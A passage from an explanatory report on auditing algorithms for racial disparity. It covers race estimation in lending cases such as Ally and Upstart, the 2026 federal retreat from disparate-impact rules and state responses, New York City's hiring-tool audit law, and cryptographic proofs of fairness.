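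Controlling for differences between applicants is most useful for testing loan officers, who may treat two similar applicants differently. This is much less useful for testing an algorithm. A model that doesn't use race gives the same answer to any two people with the same inputs, so a test that fully controls for those inputs will find no racial gap, even if the inputs are unreasonable. The tester also needs to check whether a different model could predict repayment about as well with a smaller racial disparity.

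### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The simplest way to search is to remove or replace one input at a time and see what happens to accuracy and to the approval gap. Testers can also train many models to reduce both prediction errors and the disparity:

Quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × measured disparity

When λ is zero, the software optimizes only for accuracy. With a higher λ, it allows more errors to reduce the disparity. The software uses estimated race during training, but the finished model doesn't need anyone's race to make a decision.

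The table below uses invented figures to compare three models, each set to approve 1,140 of the 2,000 applicants. Concordance is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to someone who defaults than to someone who repays.

| Model | Concordance | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.720 | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Alternative A | 0.718 | 49% | 59% | 0.83 |
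| Alternative B | 0.690 | 53% | 58% | 0.91 |

Alternative A approves 16 more Black applicants and 16 fewer white ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the margin of error for concordance is 0.004, the test can't show whether A is less accurate than the current model. Alternative B narrows the gap further but is clearly less accurate, so the lender would make more loans to people who can't repay them.

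Errors in estimated race can skew the search. Software designed to reduce the measured disparity may do so mainly by approving more people in heavily Black areas, where BISG identifies Black applicants most accurately. Black applicants elsewhere might gain little, and the true ratio would then improve less than the measured one.

### The Ally case

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department used estimated race to bring their best-known lending case, against the car finance company Ally. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on credit risk, and the dealer could add a markup and keep part of the extra interest.

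Ally, an auto lender, didn't record borrowers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department estimated it from names and addresses. They alleged that interest rate markups were higher by about 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers than for white borrowers. On a five-year loan of $20,000 at 6%, an extra 0.29 points adds about $160 in interest. The agencies said more than 235,000 borrowers had paid too much since April 2011. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and $18 million in penalties.

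The agencies brought similar cases against other car lenders between 2014 and 2016. Xin and colleagues note that critics questioned whether estimates of race were reliable enough to justify such large penalties. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report.

The agencies and the industry also disagreed about which factors to control for. The agencies argued that Ally's minimum rate already reflected each borrower's credit risk, so risk couldn't justify a difference in markups. The industry replied that markups also varied with location, the type of car and competition between dealers. This is a reasonable objection if, for example, Black borrowers tended to live in places where dealers charged everyone more. That pattern would explain the gap, but Ally would still have needed a good business reason for a policy that allowed it.

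Compensating borrowers was harder because the agencies needed a list of people to pay, and any list based on estimated race will include some white borrowers and leave out some Black ones.

In March 2013, the CFPB issued guidance warning lenders that they could be liable for racial disparities in the dealer markups their policies allowed. The Government Accountability Office decided in 2017 that this guidance legally counted as a rule, which meant Congress could overturn it. Congress did so, and President Trump signed the resolution in May 2018. The resolution also stops the CFPB from reissuing the guidance in much the same form. It didn't change ECOA, undo Ally's settlement or restrict the use of BISG.

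### Testing the estimates on mortgages

Mortgage records include race, so researchers can compare disparities calculated from estimated race with those calculated from recorded race. The car finance industry paid for one of the first such studies, by Baines and Courchane in 2014. They found that BISG identified fewer than a quarter of Black applicants with an 80% probability cut-off. Xin and colleagues report that both this study and Zhang's 2018 mortgage study found that BISG tends to overstate racial disparities in regressions.

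Later studies found that BISG can also understate disparities. Greenwald and colleagues (2024) used images to judge the race of small-business owners and found that BISG understated the gap in loan approval rates between Black and white owners by 43%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7. Voicu's 2018 study found that the same could happen with mortgages, depending on how researchers used BISG's probabilities.

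These results are compatible because the direction of the error depends on whether a gap arises mainly between areas or within them, which may vary by lender and type of loan. The auto industry was therefore right that the estimates could be badly wrong, but the mortgage studies don't show that Ally's true disparities were smaller than the agencies alleged.

Mortgage applicants are also an imperfect guide to other borrowers. They can consider buying a home, so they are probably better off than many people who need a car loan. Because BISG tends to miss Black people in affluent areas, it may do worse with mortgage applicants than with other borrowers. A bank that also makes mortgages can at least check BISG against its own mortgage records before using it for other loans.

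### The Upstart monitorship

The best-known outside review of a lender's algorithm began with a dispute over Upstart's use of education data. Upstart, an online lending platform, uses applicants' education as well as their credit history to predict repayment. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's offers to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

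The comparison showed that the choice of university could affect the price, but it couldn't show how Black applicants fared overall. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax review its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and March 2024.

Relman Colfax estimated applicants' race with BISG and compared approvals and prices between groups. It found a substantial gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It then looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap and found some it thought Upstart should consider.

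Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on whether an alternative model predicted repayment well enough to replace the existing one. The monitorship ended without agreement, and Relman Colfax had no power to make Upstart change its model.

In the invented example above, a monitor could argue that the lender should adopt Alternative A because the test found no clear difference in accuracy. The lender could reply that A is still probably slightly worse, and that even a small loss of accuracy is expensive across many thousands of loans. More data might show that the difference of 0.002 is real, but would not settle whether it is large enough to justify keeping the current model. Both sides would need to agree before the search on how much accuracy or money a smaller disparity is worth.

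The monitor had access that outsiders rarely get and published its reports, but the review depended on Upstart's consent. Few lenders have reason to invite this much scrutiny unless they fear a lawsuit or a regulator, and the threat of federal action has since become much weaker.

### The CFPB drops disparate impact

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had called it the "effects test". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the new text states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

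The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports the bureau's conclusion that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. This breaks sharply with almost 50 years of regulation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

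The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. Regulation B still generally bans asking about race, so lenders outside the mortgage market have to estimate it if they want to look for disparities, though they now have less legal reason to do so.

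Intentional discrimination is still illegal, so a lender takes a legal risk if it chooses an input as a stand-in for race. A test based on estimated race can still help detect such an input. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read to allow disparate-impact claims. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit point out that this law and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act now create different rules for lenders, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). Federal disparate-impact claims remain strongest for mortgages, where race is on record, and have weakened most for the loans that regulators can test only with estimates of race.

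The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed that lawsuit in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue that ECOA itself allows disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no authority to remove them. Both companies help lenders test their models for discrimination, so they have relevant expertise and a financial interest in the outcome.

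They did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case continues. The two sides are due to finish filing written arguments on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well decide that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. Such a ruling would prevent a future CFPB from restoring the effects test unless Congress changed the statute.

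The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. They are challenging the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Legal Defense Fund, which had helped set up the Upstart monitorship, is one of the organisations representing them.

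### States take over

Some states were already applying disparate impact to lending algorithms. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts's attorney general that it had failed to test its models properly for unfair disparities. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The dispute over Upstart also concerned a model based partly on where applicants had studied.

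Illinois has gone further by writing the theory into its civil rights law for credit. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) describes the act, which covers loans and credit cards. The governor signed it on 31 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A practice with a discriminatory effect is illegal if it isn't necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, or if another practice could serve that purpose with less discriminatory effect. The second condition gives lenders a strong reason to search for alternative models, and for most credit they will have to use estimates of race to do so.

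The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. Lenders object that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A search for a less discriminatory model is open to the same objection, because it uses estimated race to choose between models. But the chosen model can still apply the same race-blind criteria to every applicant.

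California has focused on examining lenders. Its Fair Lending Examination Act, AB 801, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026). The state's financial regulator must check banks, credit unions and mortgage companies for discrimination in mortgage lending at least once every four years. Banks and credit unions with very little mortgage business are exempt. The regulator can accept another agency's examination instead of doing its own, and can examine a bank or credit union less often if it was fully compliant at its last review.

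The law requires the regulator to make sure lenders correct any violations, including discriminatory effects that a legitimate business interest doesn't explain. An earlier version tied this requirement to the Unruh Civil Rights Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the Unruh Act covers only intentional discrimination, so legislators tied the requirement to the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act instead.

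Supporters argued that existing protections mean little if nobody checks whether lenders follow them. Banking groups replied that the examinations would duplicate other reviews and take staff and money away from lending. The option to accept another agency's work could reduce the duplication, but it will save less effort if federal agencies examine fewer lenders.

Legislators also narrowed the bill from all lending to mortgages. As a result, California's examiners will usually have records of applicants' race, and the act does not require them to test car loans, credit cards or personal loans. The regulator must keep its findings confidential, so borrowers and researchers won't be able to see the results for any particular lender.

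## What makes such an audit credible?

None of the company audits described so far lets the public check the figures from start to finish. Airbnb and LinkedIn measured themselves, Meta's reviewer worked from Meta's totals, and Upstart's monitor had good access but no power to change the model. Five questions help in deciding how far to trust an audit:

1. Who chooses and pays the auditor? An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid bad news. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, cite evidence from air-pollution monitoring that third-party auditors, as well as the firms they inspected, reported false data.
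2. What can the auditor see? With only group totals, an auditor can check a company's division but not whether it counted the right people.
3. Who sets the metric and the threshold? If a lender approves 96% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.94, which looks good. But the lender refuses Black applicants two and a half times as often. A company that picks its metric after seeing the results can pick the kinder one.
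4. What does the company publish? A ratio means little without the size of each group and the number of people whose race is missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items for every audit report, including how far the results move when the software runs again with a different random seed. None of the nine requires a company to collect more demographic data.
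5. What follows a failure? If a company can fail and carry on as before, the audit may inform people but doesn't protect them. Heavy penalties have a drawback too, because they give companies a reason to hide bad results or not to look for them.

| | Airbnb | LinkedIn | Meta (housing ads) | Upstart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | No outside auditor | No outside auditor | Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse; the Justice Department consented | Upstart, by agreement with two outside groups |
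| What could outsiders see? | Published material only | Published material only | View totals for each ad, and tests on invented data | Approvals, prices and possible alternative models |
| Who set the metric and threshold? | Airbnb; no threshold | LinkedIn | Meta and the Justice Department, in a court order | No agreed limit on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose |
| What came out? | Methods and a success rate for each group | Methods and conclusions, but not the gaps | Coverage results and the reviewer's reports | Four reports |
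| What would follow a failure? | Airbnb decides | LinkedIn decides | The court could enforce its order | The monitor could only recommend changes |

Meta's audit does best on thresholds and consequences, and Upstart's does best on access. Airbnb has no outside auditor, but it published an unflattering result, which is some reason to believe that result. LinkedIn published less than Airbnb, although its favourable conclusion would need more support.

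### Checking the sums but not the data

The measures that protect users' privacy also make an audit harder to check. Airbnb and LinkedIn delete the individual records behind their results, and Meta keeps no racial estimates in its user database. A later auditor can't pick 100 people and check their racial labels, because the list of labels no longer exists.

The auditor can still recalculate the result from the totals, but that verifies only the company's arithmetic. Suppose a lender reports that it approved 450 of 1,000 Black applicants and 550 of 1,000 white ones. The auditor divides 45% by 55% and confirms that the ratio is 0.82. But the lender's software accidentally dropped 100 Black applicants whom the model had refused, an error the auditor cannot detect from the totals. The true Black approval rate is 450 out of 1,100, or 41%, and the true ratio is 0.74.

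Guidehouse was in much the same position with Meta, because it had no individual-level data from the real ads. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse also received no cost data, so it could not have noticed that VRS made ads more expensive. They suggest a reviewer could strengthen its audit by running test ads.

Better checks are compatible with privacy. An auditor could draw a random sample while the data still exist, compare it with the original records, and keep only the error rate. It could also add fake applicants with known characteristics and see whether they are counted in the right totals. Or it could hold one of the encryption keys, so that the company couldn't run a test alone and discard a bad result. The company and the auditor would have to arrange these checks before the company deletes any data.

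### Passing the audit and behaving differently elsewhere

Even an auditor with accurate data may be testing a different system from the one people use. A company could recognise the auditor's account or test file and send it to a fairer model. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. A company could also audit one version of a model and release another. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related risk called "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models with the best figures.

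A small change can be enough to pass. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. To reach 0.80, it has to show the auditor a Black approval rate of 48%, so it needs to alter the answers for only 3% of Black applicants. The auditor could catch this by comparing the lender's answers with the decisions that applicants really received. If the auditor checks n randomly chosen Black applicants:

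Chance of finding at least one altered answer = 1 − 0.97^n

The chance reaches 95% with 99 applicants. The hard part is getting the real decisions without going through the lender. Asking applicants for their letters might work.

Auditors can also be harder to deceive if they already know the right answers for some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. For example, if an auditor privately knows which of a group of borrowers repaid their loans, a lender that alters its answers to look fair may also look suspiciously inaccurate. This limits how much unfairness the lender can hide, though it can still hide some. A public dataset doesn't offer the same protection, because the lender can also see it and shape its answers to fit.

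Another defence is to use the system as an ordinary customer would. In their 2025 test of VRS, Imana and colleagues used only tools open to any advertiser. Meta would have found it harder to give them special treatment than to adjust a file for Guidehouse. However, a platform may notice unusual accounts and close them, as Airbnb did during the 2015 experiment.

Auditors can also study decisions that a company made before it knew about the audit. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software to employers. Its models had scored the applicants between December 2018 and December 2022, so it couldn't change those decisions for the study. Pymetrics supplied the records itself, but an auditor could check them by rerunning a sample, because its models always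 give the same score to the same inputs. The researchers did ask pymetrics to score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 models, and got results for 939 of those applicants, but their purpose was to study repeated rejection, not to check the records.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A company may refuse to show an auditor its model because competitors could copy it. A zero-knowledge proof could get around this. It is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a lender's approval ratio, it might work like this:

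1. The lender feeds its model, together with a secret random number, into a function that produces a short code. It publishes the code, which is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender can't find a different model that produces the same one.
2. The auditor chooses a test dataset, a metric and a threshold, such as an approval ratio of at least 0.8.
3. The lender runs the model on the data, and its software writes out the whole calculation as a long list of equations.
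4. The lender sends the auditor a proof that the equations all hold, that they use the committed model, and that the ratio is at least 0.8.
5. The auditor's software checks the proof against the published code.
6. Whenever the lender makes a real decision, it adds a proof that the same model made it. Otherwise it could commit to a fair model and use another one on customers.

In one common approach, the software turns the equations into polynomials, and the auditor tests them at a random point instead of checking every equation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor chooses from 2 × 10^18 points, a false claim has less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

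Producing these proofs used to take too long for large models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reduced the work in *FairZK* by calculating an upper limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and a summary of the data, instead of running the model on every record. Their system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which they estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier systems. However, the limit may be much higher than the model's actual disparity.

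A proof also can't show that the data are right. The lender that dropped 100 refused applicants could produce a valid proof that its ratio was 0.82. If the dataset contains BISG estimates that miss Black applicants in affluent areas, the lender can prove the ratio for those estimates but not for the applicants' real races. Cryptography can guard against a switched model or a false calculation, but someone still has to check where the data came from.

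### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best-studied attempt to make companies audit their algorithms. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, and it covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

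The law leaves most other decisions to employers and their auditors. An employer can hire any auditor who doesn't work for it or the tool's vendor, took no part in developing or using the tool, and has no significant financial interest in either company. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the rules don't settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although discrimination laws still apply.

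In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. But the researchers couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules.

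Employers also seem to hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be sensible for an employer, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

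The city did little to find such employers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025, which the law firm DLA Piper summarizes in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The city's complaints line also misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls. DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

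### What happens when race is missing

The audits that employers do publish often leave people out. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. DCWP writes in its guidance, "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit," so auditors can't fill these gaps with BISG or any other estimate. Applicants whose race is unknown are therefore left out of the calculation, and the employer only has to report how many there are.

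To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had:

Lowest rate = selected members / (known members + people with missing data)

Highest rate = (selected members + people with missing data) / (known members + people with missing data)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of the group with the highest selection rate. The reported impact ratio is 0.91. If the race of another 50 applicants is missing, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21.

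Among audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme. When the researchers instead divided these people between groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an audit that reports one exact ratio.

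New York bars auditors from estimating the race of real applicants, but employers with too little data of their own can use "test data", which can include fictional applicants. DCWP sets no requirements for test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Some auditors go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for Local Law 144 that also examines the company's governance and its assessment of the tool's risks. But employers who want an easy audit can choose a different auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit from that firm reporting a failure.

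### Tools that pass only on average

A tool can also pass because the audit combines different jobs. Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The invented figures below show how these opposite effects can cancel out.

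| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black selection rate / white selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in the pymetrics data, which covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model then recommended some of them to the employer. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people. The ratio is 0.90, so pymetrics passes the 80% test, as the company's researchers had already reported.

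The results were worse for individual positions. The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people, respectively. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

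These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. In an earlier study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. The disparities may have arisen because later applicants differed from the people in the training data. An audit of how a company builds its models therefore cannot replace an audit of real decisions.

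New York's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, which is how US employment guidelines already work. However, many positions have too few applicants to test this way. The researchers' test for Black applicants covered only 772 of the 1,746 positions, partly because they excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A sensible audit would report both the combined result and the results for every position with enough applicants.

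About 60% of the applicants in the study had no recorded race, and the researchers had no names from which to estimate it. They expect they undercounted the problem. They also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they can't say whether the disparities were illegal or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Other vendors' tools, such as those that read CVs, may behave differently.

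The study does well on independence, because the data agreement barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. But pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU requires audits of the largest platforms, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, but these audits cover compliance with the Digital Services Act as a whole. Under Article 37, each platform pays for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and a platform can't keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the opinion isn't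 fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

These rules give auditors much better access than Guidehouse had at Meta. But the act sets no metric or limit for racial disparities. It requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to non-discrimination. An auditor could decide that a platform has assessed those risks properly without measuring whether its algorithms treat ethnic groups differently, which would usually require estimating users' ethnicity or asking them for it. A positive opinion under Article 37 is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

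### Should companies measure themselves?

Unlike an annual outside audit, a company's own testing can check a model before release and after every change, and can trace a disparity to its cause in the company's code. The company can do this without giving users' data to another organization. Airbnb measured its booking gap from records that no outside researcher had. Bogen recommends safeguards, including separate teams to oversee the work, a review of each proposed use of demographic data, and openness about how the company handles the data. If companies had to publish every internal test, their lawyers might advise them to run fewer.

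The main argument for outside audits is that companies decide what to look for as well as what to release. In the pymetrics case, the company's researchers and the outside team used the same 80% benchmark, but only the outside team applied it to each position and found the disparities.

Company testing and outside auditing work better together. The company can run frequent tests, while an outside auditor sets the metric in advance, checks a sample of the data and buys the service like any other customer. At Airbnb, for instance, an auditor could check some of the outside partner's racial labels against the names and photos before the company deletes the IDs.

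## What do current laws allow, require or discourage?

As of December 2026, US law still lets most companies estimate people's race to look for disparities, but the federal government has largely stopped acting on such disparities. Some states still act on them, and a few regulators encourage or require testing. In the EU, the main obstacle is privacy law, although an amendment in July 2026 made it easier to use ethnicity data to detect bias.

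### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, federal agencies were still promising to police algorithms. They said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing discrimination laws applied to automated systems just as they did to other practices.

President Trump reversed this policy a year later. His executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority, to review pending ones within 45 days, and to review consent judgments (court-approved settlements) that relied on disparate impact within 90 days. Meta's housing-ad settlement could have come under this review, depending on how much the Justice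 Department thought it relied on disparate impact.

In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* notes that the department repealed them without first asking for public comment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue under such rules, so private lawsuits can't replace the department's enforcement. The repeal matters more to bodies such as universities and hospitals than to most platforms.

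The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD, the housing department, announced it would focus first on intentional discrimination and in January 2026 proposed removing all its disparate-impact rules. In mid-2026, the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* still described the removal as a proposal. The CFPB had stopped looking for disparate impact before its new lending rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

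An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants and state attorneys general can still bring disparate-impact cases over jobs and housing, including mortgages. Borrowers can even argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But federal agencies' retreat from disparate-impact enforcement removes an important check, because federal examiners can inspect a lender's records without suing it, whereas a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and knows little about how others fared.

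### The argument over disparate impact

Trump's main argument is that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. His order says the law creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever racial groups have different results, so companies have to consider race and balance their results to avoid being sued. He says this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He also argues that employers have given up useful hiring tests for fear of lawsuits.

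The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that supports disparate-impact law, replies that the order misdescribes the legal test. The disparity must be substantial, and showing it is only the first step in a case. Plaintiffs may also have to find a less discriminatory alternative, which can be complicated and expensive. The coalition also argues that replacing an unnecessary barrier with a fairer rule for everyone is not racial balancing.

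The critics are right about the legal test. But Trump's practical concern is reasonable, because a company may abandon a useful fairness test to avoid the cost of defending it, even if the company would probably win.

The constitutionality of disparate-impact claims is less settled. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act. Justice Kennedy wrote that limits on them, such as the rule that a statistical gap alone isn't enough, avoid "serious constitutional questions". The coalition reads the decision as rejecting the constitutional objection. A future court could still decide that some disparate-impact claims go beyond those limits.

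### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose a lender tests its model and finds that the model approves Black applicants at 75% of the rate for white applicants. If the lender keeps the model, a plaintiff may obtain the test results and argue that the lender knew about the problem. If it lowers the required credit score for Black applicants only, it treats people differently because of their race, which is illegal. The lender can avoid both problems, at least for a while, by never running the test.

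Correcting a disparity can lead to a lawsuit, as it did in the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and almost everyone who scored high enough was white, while none were Black. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had passed then sued for intentional discrimination and won. The Court held that, to discard the results, the city needed "a strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using them. It also held that the city had not properly checked whether the exam was job-related or whether a better alternative existed.

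The *Ricci* ruling doesn't stop companies from fixing their algorithms. The Court distinguished between throwing out results that people had already earned and designing a fair test beforehand. By analogy, a lender faces less legal risk if it compares models before using them, documents its business reasons, and applies the chosen model to everyone the same way. But *Ricci* was an employment case, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat a lender or an advertising platform.

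The CFPB's new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for race if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. A lender that adds an input because it is common among Black applicants could therefore face a claim that it intended to favour them. A lender that removed an input because it harmed Black applicants and did little to predict repayment would have a better defence.

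Not testing also carries legal risk. Plaintiffs can estimate race once a lawsuit gives them access to a lender's records, and Massachusetts pursued the student lender Earnest partly for inadequate testing. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under housing law and many state laws. Companies may respond by having lawyers oversee the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential, which would let them find problems without informing the public.

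### States that still enforce the theory

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, issued joint guidance responding to the federal changes. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they write that disparate-impact law remains in force and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. They also recommend that organisations collect data as one way to make sure their practices are fair.

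The guidance creates no new duties, and the attorneys general keep full discretion over whom to prosecute, so a company that follows their advice and finds a disparity gets no immunity. But the guidance makes it harder for a company operating nationally to treat the federal retreat as permission to stop looking for disparities.

Some states also have laws specifically about AI. Illinois bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but doesn't prescribe a particular test. California's employment regulations give employers a more direct reason to test. Since October 2025, evidence of an employer's bias testing of automated tools, and of its response to the results, has been relevant to discrimination claims. New York City's hiring law remains the clearest example of a requirement to test for racial bias.

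The federal government may challenge such laws. Trump's 2025 order told the attorney general to look for ways to override state disparate-impact laws, and in December 2025 he ordered that a task force be created to sue over state AI regulation. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights considers the legal arguments weak. Even so, a company might delay setting up a testing programme if it thinks a court could soon strike down the law that requires one.

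### Insurance regulators and estimated race

Colorado has proposed one of the most detailed tests based on estimated race. A 2021 state law bans insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers, which Xin and colleagues still described as a draft in 2026. Each year, an insurer would:

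1. Estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names.
2. Use a regression to compare approvals and premiums between racial groups, controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
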